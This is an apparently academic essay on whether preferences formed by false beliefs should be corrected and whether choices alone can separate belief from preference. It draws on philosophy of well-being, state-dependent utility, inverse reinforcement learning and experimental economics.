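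*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) leaves open what an AI should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health. Rewinding by reasons, which undoes only the values that depend on the error, would remove the wish to smoke. If the person had also made friends during cigarette breaks, it would keep those friendships, because the person now has other reasons to value them. Rewinding by date, which restores the values the person had before the error, would drop the friendships too.

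## Whether a false belief discredits the preference it produced

The smoker's friendships began with a false belief about health but no longer depend on it, while the wish to smoke still depends on that belief. The four proposals differ most in how they treat preferences that, like the friendships, outlast the error that helped produce them.

### Premises, conditions and causes

Suppose a pilgrim prefers to drink at spring A and believes that a saint is buried there. The belief could be a premise, if the pilgrim wants to honour the saint and infers from the belief that A is the place to drink. It could be a condition, if the pilgrim wants to drink at A provided that the saint is there, as the wedding guest wanted to go provided that the friend wanted them to come. Or it could be only a past cause, if it first brought the pilgrim to A but, after years of visits, the pilgrim loves drinking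 there for its own sake and rarely thinks about the saint.

If there is no saint at either spring, the pilgrim loses the reason to favour A, whether the belief was a premise or a condition. The two cases differ if the saint turns out to lie at B. A pilgrim who used the belief as a premise now wants to drink at B, while one whose preference was conditional on the belief loses interest in A without gaining any in B.

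The table gives each spring's expected utility, assuming the pilgrim is as ill as the traveller, the preference connected with the saint is worth 0.5, and the better model gives A a 0.3 chance of healing.

| Role of the belief | No saint at either spring | Saint at B |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | A 0.3, B 0.7 | A 0.3, B 1.2 |
| Condition | A 0.3, B 0.7 | A 0.3, B 0.7 |
| Past cause | A 0.8, B 0.7 | A 0.8, B 0.7 |

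A belief can also play more than one role. Suppose 0.3 of the 0.5 came from wanting to honour the saint and 0.2 from love of the place. Then A scores 0.5 once the belief about the saint is removed, and the pilgrim should drink at B.

Whether a false belief discredits a preference depends largely on exactly what the agent wants. In an example that Jian discusses, someone wants to fetch the glass of gin in front of them, but the glass contains petrol. A desire for that very glass of gin cannot be satisfied. A desire for a glass of gin within reach might still be satisfied if another is nearby, and a desire for any gin at all involves no mistake about the glass. Jian considers mistaken desires for ends defective because they are infeasible. On that account, a desire to drink at the saint's spring is defective if there is no such spring, but a desire to drink at this spring is not.

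### What the pilgrim should do

The hard case is the pilgrim who now values drinking at A for its own sake, at 0.5. Suppose the pilgrim can reach only one spring while ill. Under the old beliefs, A scores 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 and B scores 0.2. The better model corrects both the chance of healing and the story about the saint. A still scores higher (0.8 to 0.7) if the pilgrim keeps the attachment, but B scores higher (0.7 to 0.3) without it. This pilgrim really has the taste for A that Armstrong's replay wrongly attributed to the traveller.

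If we reproduce the old rankings, the pilgrim goes to A, whether we preserve past choices, the ranking of actions or the ranking of outcomes. Recalculation also favours A, because it keeps basic preferences and the pilgrim already valued A for its own sake when the correction came. How the pilgrim came to value A makes no difference to the calculation.

On a full-information account, the attachment counts at whatever strength it would have after the pilgrim had taken in the facts, including how the attachment arose. The pilgrim should drink at A only if that strength is above 0.4. If it fell to 0.3, A would score 0.6 and the pilgrim should go to B, though still fond of A.

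Rewinding by date favours B, since the pilgrim had no feelings about A before hearing of the saint. Rewinding by reasons is harder to apply, because people who value something for its own sake may have no further reason to give. If enjoying the place is reason enough, as enjoying reading was for the member of Demski's community, the pilgrim keeps the attachment. If every basic preference needed independent support, the pilgrim might have to give up the wish to get well too.

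### Whether a bad origin is enough

Rewinding by date treats the history of a preference as a reason to drop it. This has some force, since without the story about the saint the pilgrim would have gone to B and never missed A. The reasoning is compelling for beliefs: someone who learns that their only evidence for the saint was a forged chronicle should stop believing in the grave, because a forgery isn't evidence of where anyone is buried. But the pilgrim's love of drinking at A isn't a claim about the world, so it can't be false, as Hume pointed out about passions in general. Its origin would matter if the pilgrim treated it as evidence, for example by taking the feeling as a sign that A is holy.

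Heathwood considers someone who wants a vacuum-powered haircutting device only because of a late-night infomercial. Such buyers often no longer want the device when it arrives. On Heathwood's theory, getting it then does them no good, because a desire counts only if it lasts until it is satisfied. If they are still pleased with it, getting it does them some good, though those who broke their budget to buy it would typically have been better off without it. Heathwood denies that an objectionable origin alone makes a desire defective. On this view, the pilgrim's 0.5 depends on whether they still want A's water when they drink it.

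People who have learned to want little because they live under oppression are a harder case. Many philosophers would discount these adaptive preferences and ask what the people would want under better conditions. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that it is a mistake to erase or replace the preferences like this. Lemaire thinks a theory based on actual attitudes can still explain why these people's well-being shouldn't consist only in getting what they have adapted to. For instance, a woman who was taught that girls can't learn mathematics might be content at home but also curious about how bridges stand up. Correcting her belief would let her act on her curiosity, and nobody would have to remove her contentment.

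These cases and the argument about opposition to slavery suggest that if a preference arose from a factual error, that is a reason to check whether the preference still depends on that error.

### Enoch's watch

If a preference can survive the discovery that a false belief produced it, one might ask what justifies correcting preferences at all. David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises this challenge for theories on which things are good because of the attitudes people would have under ideal conditions. Enoch's argument covers theories of morality, reasons for action and well-being, and Sobel replies to it for well-being.

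Enoch compares idealizing a person's desires to repairing a watch. Repairing a watch makes sense because there is a correct time, which a working watch is more likely to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to repair it. Similarly, if the pilgrim's attachment makes drinking at A good for them, a better-informed attachment can't be closer to the truth. A person could improve their attitudes to detect value that was already there, but justifying idealization this way would mean giving up the idea that attitudes make things good.

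Enoch also considers the defence that informed desires give more plausible answers. For example, they don't imply that drinking petrol is good for someone who has mistaken it for gin. He replies that a theory needs something else in its favour, because many theories can be constructed to give the right answers. Mariqueo-Russell (2023) explains in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being* that one could make any theory do so by adding enough arbitrary exceptions.

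Another defence, which David Lewis suggested, is that people ordinarily try to imagine something more fully when they are unsure whether it would be good for them. Enoch thinks they do so because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact about its value to discover. The remaining defence admits that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offers a replacement that keeps the useful parts. Enoch accepts that his arguments don't refute this defence. That is a large concession because, as Sobel notes, Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all offered their theories in roughly this spirit.

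Refusing all correction also has a drawback. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) criticizes a simple relativism on which something is wrong for you if and only if you disapprove of it. On this view, any moral attitude you hold is correct for you, so moral progress is impossible and reflection is pointless. The objection is weaker against a theory of well-being such as Heathwood's, because people can still be wrong about what will satisfy their desires and what other effects will follow.

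Enoch's challenge applies to changes in the pilgrim's utilities, not to the correction of the probabilities. Whether A heals doesn't depend on what anyone believes, so correcting the probability from 0.8 to 0.3 is like setting an ordinary watch to the right time.

Enoch does ask, though, why Donald Hubin's view, on which only intrinsic motivations matter, should count some actual desires and ignore others. The same question applies to recalculation, since it keeps basic preferences but not derived ones. Mariqueo-Russell mentions a good answer, that counting both would count the same benefit more than once. Two travellers might recover at the same spring, though one of them also had to want a map, a guide and a cup along the way. If satisfying each of those desires counted, that traveller would be better off merely for having needed more steps.

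### Sobel's reply and Enoch's rejoinder

Sobel doubts that philosophers chose full information as a standard in order to reach answers they already wanted, because it is very hard to know what a fully informed person would want. The designers of Sobel's ice cream test choose the conditions only to give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour, so they can run it double-blind, without knowing or caring which flavour will win.

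This is also Sobel's answer to the watch. The procedure does have a fact to get right, but that fact is what the option is like, not how good it is. It matters because a desire based on a false picture, as with the high-school sweetheart, isn't really for the option itself.

Jian objects that this reply works better for theories based on what people would like than for theories based on what they are motivated to bring about. A pregnant woman may commit herself to being a full-time mother without knowing what it involves, and not care whether she will enjoy it. If her commitment is what gives her a reason, it isn't obvious that learning she won't enjoy the life would cancel that reason. A pilgrim might likewise be committed to drinking at A, however unpleasant the water.

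In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch answers Sobel and maintains the challenge. He again observes that philosophers who explain normative facts by our responses rarely count all our actual responses, and instead privilege some. Informed desires may fit their objects better, but one can press this point against Sobel by asking why a better fit should give a desire more authority if no desire is more correct than any other.

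Sobel's answer is most convincing when someone has badly misunderstood what they want, as Alfred did when he took a robot for a puppy. But the pilgrim has drunk at A for years, knows what the water and the place are like, and was wrong only about a grave and the chance of a cure. If the pilgrim would still be attached to A with an accurate picture of it, then by Sobel's standard the attachment really is to A, whatever first caused it. So neither Enoch's challenge nor Sobel's reply supports dropping the attachment because of its origin. If Enoch's challenge succeeds, there is no reason to correct it, and Sobel's reply justifies correcting only desires that accurate information would change.

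### Letting other preferences outweigh the mistaken ones

Another response to the challenge is to stop idealizing. In *Philosopher Spotlight* (2021), the philosopher Eden Lin summarizes a 2019 paper on theories that base welfare on people's favourable attitudes. Lin argues that these theories need not consider only the attitudes people would have if they were fully informed or fully rational. According to Jian, Lin counts misinformed desires but expects other desires often to outweigh them, as Heathwood does in the case of the polluted river.

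In the pilgrim's case, if p is the probability that A heals, A scores p + 0.5 and B scores 1 − p, so A is better only if p is above 0.25. At 0.3, the attachment is just enough to make A better. At 0.2, the pilgrim should go to B, which scores 0.8 to A's 0.7, because health matters more, not because anything is wrong with the attachment.

This approach doesn't require the pilgrim to decide which attachments are legitimate, but it puts no limit on the harm a mistaken one can do. A pilgrim who valued A at 1.5 should drink there even if B were certain to cure the illness and A certain not to. Someone who thinks a swindler's story about a saint shouldn't have this effect will want a further test.

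Lin doesn't believe that welfare depends entirely on favourable attitudes, partly because of what such theories imply about newborn infants. But Lin thinks it plausible that something like getting what one wants is one of several basic goods, so it still matters which desires count.

### Letting the corrected pilgrim decide

The further test could be to correct the pilgrim's factual beliefs, explain how the attachment arose, and let the pilgrim decide whether to keep it. Mariqueo-Russell thinks Enoch somewhat overstates the case against idealization, and that it can be reasonable to revise some of a person's attitudes in light of others more fundamental to that person. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that subjectivism requires some idealization, though not the kind most of its defenders use. Letting the pilgrim decide relies on the pilgrim's own standards, so this test is less open to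 Rosati's doubt about whether an informed self has any authority.

But it can easily beg the question. Suppose the pilgrim compares keeping the attachment and drinking at A with losing it and drinking at B. With utilities that include the attachment, keeping it scores 0.8 and losing it 0.7. With utilities that leave it out, keeping it scores 0.3 and losing it 0.7. The first set favors keeping the attachment and the second favors losing it, so the choice of which set to judge with determines the answer.

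The test is still informative when the pilgrim decides against the attachment while continuing to feel it, perhaps because they resent having been deceived. Their other values then outweigh the attachment even when it is given full weight, and nobody has assumed in advance that it should go. A decision to keep the attachment is weaker evidence, because the attachment itself may have made the difference.

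The pilgrim could instead judge using only values that don't concern either spring. Some people care about continuing a tradition however it began, while others can't bear to act on what was once a lie. Judging by such values avoids the circle as long as they don't come from the same error. If the pilgrim respects tradition only because the imaginary saint supposedly preached it, the judgment is still circular.

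A more modest test is to tell the pilgrim the truth and see whether the attachment lasts. This requires no judgement about which values are legitimate. If it does last, the pilgrim probably didn't hold the attachment only as a conclusion from the belief or on condition that the belief was true, though a feeling can also linger from habit. The order in which the pilgrim learns the facts may affect the result. Mariqueo-Russell notes that Railton expected this effect to be small when people learn a great deal, but human minds can't take in that much at once. The pilgrim has only a few facts to consider and can do so in more than one order.

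If the attachment disappears, one might still ask whether the earlier wish has any claim on the pilgrim. Mariqueo-Russell uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between desires that are conditional on their own persistence and desires that aren't. A childhood wish to be a zookeeper gives an adult no reason to work in a zoo, but someone who writes a will wants it followed after death, when they can no longer want anything. A fondness for A's water is probably more like the childhood wish. A vow to drink there every year, whatever the pilgrim later came to feel, is more like the will. But if the pilgrim made the vow to please the saint, it rested on a premise that has turned out to be false.

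Suppose a pilgrim is unsure whether the attachment should count in full or not at all, and let c be their confidence that it should count in full. If it is reasonable to weight the attachment by c, A scores 0.3 + 0.5c, which is more than B's 0.7 only when c is above 0.8. A pilgrim who is 70% confident should therefore drink at B. They can do so without giving up the attachment, and if they recover, they can return to A on a later journey, when their health is no longer at stake.

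## Whether past choices show which preferences rested on the error

The pilgrim is attached to spring A, while the traveller only misjudged the chance of a cure there, so correcting the odds should affect them differently. But both have gone to A whenever they fell ill. Someone who has only a record of those visits, or an agent that remembers what it did but not why, must infer from the visits whether a preference or a false belief led to them. This is difficult because different combinations of beliefs and preferences can produce exactly the same choices, which economists call the identification problem.

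### Two readings of one ranking

Let p(s) be the probability an agent gives to state s, and u(a, s) the utility of taking action a in that state, so that each state adds p(s) × u(a, s) to the action's expected utility. Now pick any other probabilities q, as long as they give some chance to every state that p does, and adjust the utilities to compensate:

v(a, s) = u(a, s) × p(s)/q(s)

In each state, q(s) × v(a, s) equals p(s) × u(a, s), because q(s) cancels. Every action therefore keeps its old expected utility. An agent with probabilities q and utilities v ranks its actions exactly as an agent with p and u does, so an observer can't tell the two agents apart by their choices.

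On the first reading of the record, the traveller thinks spring A has a 0.8 chance of being the healing spring and values a cure at 1 wherever it happens. On the second reading, the traveller thinks springs A and B are equally likely to heal, but gives a cure at A a value of 1 × 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and a cure at B a value of 1 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

| | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability that A heals | 0.8 | 0.5 |
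| Utility of a cure at A | 1 | 1.6 |
| Utility of a cure at B | 1 | 0.4 |
| Old expected utility of A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Old expected utility of B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected utility of A after correction to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Expected utility of B after correction to 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.28 |

Both readings fit everything the traveller did, and the old odds were wrong on both, but they have different implications for what the traveller should do now. If the first is right, the preference for A rested on that error and the traveller should drop it, whereas if the second is right, the traveller should still drink at A.

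There are infinitely many other readings. If the traveller's old probability for A was r, a cure at A must have been worth 0.8/r and a cure at B 0.2/(1 − r). After the correction, A scores 0.24/r and B scores 0.14/(1 − r), so A still scores higher if r was below about 0.63. If r was already 0.3, a cure at A was worth about 2.67 and a cure at B about 0.29, and the traveller had no error to correct. Armstrong's replay assumes a reading of this kind.

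### Tastes that further choices can rule out

More choices sometimes help separate belief from taste. Suppose a doctor lets the traveller choose one of two tickets for a medicine that cures the illness. The first is valid only if A is the healing spring, and the second only if B is. The traveller doesn't have to drink from either spring. A traveller who thinks A is probably the healing spring will take the first ticket, but one who thinks the springs equally likely and just loves the water at A has no reason to prefer either ticket.

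The mathematician Bruno de Finetti held in 1937 that people reveal how probable they think an event is by the terms on which they would bet on it (quoted in Baccelli 2019, *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*).

The tickets can't show whether a preference rested on a false belief if the traveller cares about which spring heals, and not just about the water. Perhaps the traveller's family taught that A is the healing spring, and life after recovery would be much happier in a world where they were right. Then any recovery, by water or by medicine, is worth 1.6 in that world and 0.4 in the other. The first ticket scores 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 and the second 0.2, the same as for someone with a false belief and no such feelings. Offering more tickets won't help, since the same multiplier applies to every outcome in a given state.

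Economists call this state-dependent utility, and it is common in real life. Suppose someone would pay the same for a promise of £100 if they fall ill next year as for one that pays £100 if they stay well. They may think illness has a probability of 0.5 and find money equally useful either way. Or they may think it has a probability of 0.2 and find money four times as useful when they are ill, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If the true probability is 0.2, then in the first case they have overestimated the risk and should pay less for the promise about illness, while in the second they have made no mistake.

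### Savage's assumption

In the 1950s, Leonard Savage seemed to show that choices can reveal an agent's beliefs. He proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, the agent behaves as if maximising expected utility with one particular set of probabilities.

But the proof yields unique probabilities only if an outcome is assumed to have the same utility in every state. If a cure must be worth the same whichever spring heals, the traveller's 0.8 and 0.2 can come only from the probabilities. Savage's representation excludes the second reading, though no choice is evidence against it.

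As Baccelli shows, both readings satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so the axioms don't justify the assumption. Two of them together exclude some kinds of state-dependence, such as wanting an umbrella in the rain and not in the sun. One requires that if the agent prefers one prize to another in some state, it prefers that prize in every state. The other requires that the agent's choice of which event to bet on doesn't depend on the prize. The second reading meets both requirements, because the traveller still prefers health to illness in both states and still prefers a bet on A to a bet on B whatever the prize. The economist Edi Karni therefore describes the uniqueness of the probabilities as "predicated on the convention that the utility function be state-independent".

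An example with two currencies, which Baccelli adapts from earlier work, shows that the inferred probability depends on the convention. A bettor is indifferent between winning a given number of dollars if some event happens and winning the same number if it doesn't. If the event happens, a euro will buy one dollar, and otherwise it will buy two. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the bettor in either case infers that the event has a probability of 1/2. An observer who assumes this about a euro infers a probability of 1/3, because the bettor would exchange a prize of one euro if the event doesn't happen for two euros if it does. Both inferences fit the same bets, so an observer can't tell from the bets which currency's value to hold fixed.

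Frank Ramsey had tried another starting point in the 1920s. He looked for an event that the agent doesn't care about in itself, which he called ethically neutral, so that bets on it would reflect only its probability. Baccelli objects that this assumes the problem is already solved, because the bets can't show that the agent doesn't care about the event. Neutrality is a fair assumption about a traveller who wants only to get well, but a poor one about somebody whose family has put its faith in spring A. An observer would need to know which of the two was choosing before using the assumption to interpret the choices.

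Attributing the wrong beliefs and values to an agent can do harm even if nobody corrects the agent's beliefs. Grant and Karni (2002), in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, study an employer who designs a contract using the probabilities and utilities that Savage's theory attributes to a worker. If these aren't the worker's real beliefs and values, the contract may lead the worker to do something that isn't in the employer's interest.

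### Hypothetical odds and the power to change them

Economists who reject Savage's convention have looked for alternatives. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) derive probabilities and utilities together from the agent's actual preferences and the preferences the agent would have if the states had stipulated probabilities. They require the hypothetical preferences to be consistent with the actual ones.

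We could apply the idea to the springs by asking the traveller which one to choose if each had an even chance of healing. On the first reading, the traveller would have no preference, because both springs would score 0.5. On the second, the traveller would choose A, by 0.8 to 0.2. The question separates the readings because it fixes the beliefs, so only the utilities can differ. But nobody has seen the traveller choose at those odds, so the record doesn't include the answer.

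Another weakness of the method, according to *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, is that it depends on an auxiliary probability that the theorist selects arbitrarily, so it doesn't guarantee a unique answer, although an earlier system by Karni and Schmeidler does. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler work within Savage's framework. They accept that many sets of probabilities fit the preferences and offer an economic reason for selecting one.

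The other replacement uses agents who can affect which state comes about. Suppose a doctor has guaranteed that the traveller will recover, and the traveller could clear a blocked channel to raise the probability that A is the healing spring from 0.5 to 0.6. On the first reading, the traveller gains nothing by clearing it, because recovery is worth 1 whichever spring heals. On the second reading, recovery is worth 1.6 if A is the healing spring and 0.4 if it isn't, so clearing the channel raises the value of the guaranteed cure from 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1 to 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.12. A traveller who clears the channel must therefore care which spring heals.

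Dreze and Rustichini conclude in a survey that observable choices don't identify an agent's probabilities when the agent can't influence the state, and argue that choices can separate beliefs from state-dependent utilities only to the extent that it can. Baccelli proves that influence is enough to separate them if the agent can shift the probabilities in as many independent ways as there are states, which would mean two ways for the springs. The proof assumes that exerting influence reduces the agent's utility by the same amount, possibly zero, whatever it does, and that utilities depend on the state but not on the act.

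Baccelli denies that an agent's choices can reveal its beliefs only if it has influence. Some agents don't maximise expected utility with a single set of probabilities. A very cautious agent, for example, might consider several sets and judge each act by the set that makes it look worst. The probabilities then vary from act to act, as they do for an agent with influence, and under the same assumptions the cautious agent's choices can sometimes reveal its beliefs.

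Neither solution works for the traveller, who maximises expected utility and can't change which spring heals. Baccelli thinks the problem can't be solved from such an agent's choices alone.

### What long records of behaviour add

The traveller might leave a record of years of journeys, in which each choice affected the next. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that infer preferences from behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning and an older field of economics. Both fields model an agent that takes an action in some state, receives a reward and moves to another state with some probability. The agent's behaviour depends on the rewards, its beliefs about where each action leads, and how heavily it discounts the future.

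With ten states and three possible actions in each, a complete record of behaviour contains only 20 independent choice frequencies, because the three frequencies in each state add up to one. But the rewards and beliefs behind those choices contain about 300 unknowns.

In the standard model, an agent's choices vary because of passing influences that the observer can't see. On a scale set by the size of those influences,

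log(frequency of a ÷ frequency of b) = value of a − value of b

A walker who takes one path three times as often as another therefore values it more by log 3, or about 1.1. This value includes both the reward for taking the path and the value of what the walker expects to follow, and the frequencies don't show how much comes from each. Setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of its frequency treats all of the value as immediate reward. This always reproduces the walker's behaviour perfectly, but the rewards it assigns are usually wrong.

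Economists narrow the possibilities by assuming that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities, an assumption they call rational expectations. Suppose they also know the discount factor β. Even then, for any function h that assigns a number to each state, the following rewards produce the same behaviour as the true ones:

new reward for a in s = old reward for a in s + β × (expected h of the next state) − h(s)

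For example, a walker at a fork can go left to a lake, where resting is worth 2, or right to a wood, where it is worth 3. Without discounting, if h is 4 at the lake and 0 elsewhere, the new rewards are 4 for setting out on the left path and −2 for resting at the lake. The left path is still worth 2 in total, so the walker goes right as often as before.

Then a landslide diverts half the people on the left path to the wood. The left path is now worth 2.5 by the true rewards, and the right path is still better. But the left path is worth 4 + 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 by the new rewards, so an agent that had learned them would go left. The two sets of rewards can lead to different choices once the world changes or the agent replaces its model of it.

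To settle on one set of rewards, researchers usually assume they know the reward for some reference action in every state. For example, they might assume that a reader gets zero reward for giving up on a serial. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards.

All of this assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct, but someone looking for errors can't assume that. Without this assumption, known as rational expectations, the observer can no longer attribute a strange choice to the rewards, because a strange belief would explain it just as well. If the observer keeps the assumption and the agent was mistaken, the observer will misread the mistake as a reward, as in Armstrong's replay. Some newer methods learn from the recorded moves without modeling where actions lead, but Rawat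 and Rust point out that these methods still implicitly assume rational expectations, because the recorded moves follow the real odds rather than the ones the agent had in mind.

One can instead assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that servers want to win the game and set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With some further restrictions, they inferred how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances, and concluded that distorted beliefs explained the servers' suboptimal play. It is reasonable to assume that tennis players want to win, but the corresponding assumption for the traveller, that a cure is worth the same at either spring, is the point in dispute.

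### Choosing without knowing which reading is true

Sometimes the agent doesn't need to know which reading is right. If the better model had put the probability that A heals at 0.9, the traveller should go to A on both readings in the table, by 0.9 to 0.1 on the first and 1.44 to 0.04 on the second. Rawat and Rust similarly report that some predictions about changed circumstances hold for every reward that fits the behaviour.

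When the readings disagree, one option is to choose whatever has the smallest worst-case loss across all the reward functions that fit the evidence. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose this in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They observe that most existing methods instead pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit and treat it as the true one.

With the corrected probability of 0.3 and the two readings in the table, going to A loses 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 if the first reading is true, and going to B loses 0.48 − 0.28 = 0.2 if the second is, so the traveller should go to B. But if we add the reading on which the old beliefs contained no error, A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.2. Going to B could then lose 0.6, which makes A the safer choice. To apply the rule, we need a list of readings to take seriously, and past choices don't provide one.

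### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't rule out the readings that seem absurd by preferring the simplest explanation of the behaviour, even though scientists often use simplicity to choose between theories that fit the same data.

They divide an agent into a reward function R, which contains its preferences, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's biases, limitations and false beliefs. Separating the traveller's preferences from the error therefore means finding the right pair (p, R). They assume the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

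Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The one-line proof is that, for any reward function R, there is a planner that ignores R and produces the observed behaviour. Savage's agents had to maximise expected utility, and an observer who drops that requirement can attribute any preferences to the traveller.

Three of the resulting splits are especially simple:

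- The traveller wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour automatically.
- The traveller is perfectly rational and wants, in every situation, to do exactly what they in fact do. The reward is 1 for that action and 0 for any other.
- The traveller is perfectly irrational, dislikes everything they do, and always picks the action with the lowest reward.

The first reward function would make a flawless planner with the better world model indifferent between the springs. The second would make it go to A in any situation where the traveller went to A. The third would make it go anywhere but A in those situations.

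Armstrong and Mindermann measure a split's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that contains the traveller's true planner and true preferences can also produce the traveller's behaviour, by running the planner on the preferences. Turning that behaviour into any of the three splits above takes only a few more instructions. So none of the three can be much more complex than the true split, and all are close to the simplest possible.

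By this argument, simplicity works well elsewhere but fails here because changing the labels on a program's parts barely changes its length. The shortest description of the traveller's behaviour may well include a wish to get well and a probability of 0.8, since these account for many actions. An observer who prefers short programs can find that description, but still can't tell which part of it to label as what the traveller wants.

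The same method also reverses the true preferences. We can replace R with −R, and the planner with one that does for −R whatever the original did for R. The behaviour stays the same and the complexity hardly changes. On this reading, the traveller wants to stay ill but is very bad at achieving it. A machine that used this reading and the better model would send the traveller to A, where the chance of staying ill is 0.7.

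Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result to "reasonable" programming languages, which can express a few basic operations briefly. They need this restriction because a program's length depends on its language, and one could design a language in which the true split has the shortest program of all. There is no settled definition of "reasonable". They also conjecture that the true split is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so that a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answers.

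Their case for the conjecture is that human judgements about irrationality contain a lot of detail that behaviour doesn't determine. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would have to include the size of this effect for each kind of good. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and may change their minds after hearing an argument. This argument is persuasive for biases in general, but the traveller's error is a single wrong number, which takes little space to write down. For an error like that, the relevant result is the proven one, that the readings are roughly equally simple.

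### Evidence other than choices

These results leave open whether an agent can find out which of its preferences rested on an error, because they concern only what follows from behaviour, with or without a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share further assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of them, with enough data, would settle the rest.

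Suppose the traveller wrote in a diary on the morning of the journey, "A is four times as likely to heal me as B." If we make the modest assumption that people usually write what they think in their diaries, this entry supports the first reading over the second, which no number of visits to the springs could do. We need the assumption because, in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, writing in a diary is also behaviour, and some planner would produce the same sentence in a traveller who did not believe it. An artificial agent that stored its old world model separately from its utility function may not need to infer the probability, because it can look up the 0.8.

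## What other evidence can separate error from preference

The traveller's diary entry helps because it is evidence about the belief alone. An observer can also start from what the agent wants and infer the beliefs, or correct a belief and see which choices change. All of these methods need assumptions that the record of choices can't confirm.

### Measuring beliefs separately

Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who doesn't know about the mix-up will conclude that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful, and will probably be wrong about what Sam eats next. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, uses this example to explain why nobody can infer preferences from choices without information about beliefs. Under one version of revealed preference theory, economists should consider only evidence about choices. Beck calls this restriction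 problematic because verbal reports, psychology and neuroscience also seem to provide evidence about beliefs and preferences.

*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) mentions that economists have used factual questions with checkable answers to test whether people understood a choice, and eye-tracking to test whether they paid attention to the options.

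The measurement of the traveller's old belief doesn't have to be perfect. As calculated earlier, spring A stays ahead after the correction only if the traveller's old probability for it was below about 0.63. Suppose the traveller believed 0.8 but reports 0.7. The observer infers that a cure is worth 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 at A and 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 at B. With the corrected odds, A scores 0.34 and B scores 0.47, so the observer still recommends the right spring. But if the traveller reports 0.6, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.35, and the observer recommends the wrong one.

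Watching more visits wouldn't fix a bad report. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, prove a related result about machines that learn rewards from people's comparisons. Their machine can't see the true state of its surroundings, so it estimates that state with an imperfect model. More comparisons reduce part of the error in the learned rewards, but they don't remove the part that comes from the imperfect model.

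The method also fails if people report what they think now instead of what they thought when they chose. And someone has to know which belief to ask about, but nobody would ask Sam about avocado unless they already suspected a mix-up.

### Choices before and after a correction

Researchers can also correct the belief and let the person choose again. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, tried this with 1,533 people in the United States. Each person had $10 to spend on either one compact fluorescent light bulb or a pack of four incandescent bulbs. Most of them made 15 choices at different prices, read two screens of information, then made the same 15 choices again. The researchers picked one of each person's 30 choices at random and sent them the bulbs they had chosen, so people had a reason to choose carefully.

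The treatment group learned that eight years of light costs $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one, counting bulbs and electricity. The control group read about sales trends and the number of bulbs in American buildings. Before reading anything, people would pay an average of $2.90 more for the fluorescent bulb than for the incandescent pack. The cost information raised this difference by an average of $2.30. At equal prices, about 77% of the treatment group chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group.

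The natural interpretation is that the people who switched had preferred incandescent bulbs because they didn't know about the savings or weren't thinking about them. The rest, nearly a quarter of the treatment group, still preferred incandescent bulbs and presumably had other reasons. Allcott and Taubinsky conclude that ignorance and inattention might justify a subsidy of about $3 for fluorescent bulbs, but wouldn't by themselves justify banning incandescent ones.

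For this interpretation to be right, the information must have informed everyone, drawn their full attention to energy costs and had no other effect. Allcott and Taubinsky call such an intervention a "pure nudge" and consider this assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. They tested for two other effects. To check whether people were trying to please the researchers, they gave some participants a version of the information that added that fluorescent bulbs contain mercury and warm up slowly. To check whether people were trying to look consistent, they had some participants make only the second set of choices. Neither change made a detectable difference.

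People can also fail to take in a correction. In a second experiment, at a home improvement store, information had no statistically significant effect on which bulbs shoppers bought. Allcott and Taubinsky suggest that the control group may have found similar information in the store, or that the more complicated setting weakened the effect. Sticking with a choice after a correction is therefore good evidence of a preference only if the person took the correction in.

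Counting switches can also miss errors. Suppose someone values the fluorescent bulb at $6 less than the pack, then at $1 less after reading the information. They have corrected a $5 mistake, but they still choose the pack at equal prices. Allcott and Taubinsky could detect such changes because they offered the bulbs at 15 different prices.

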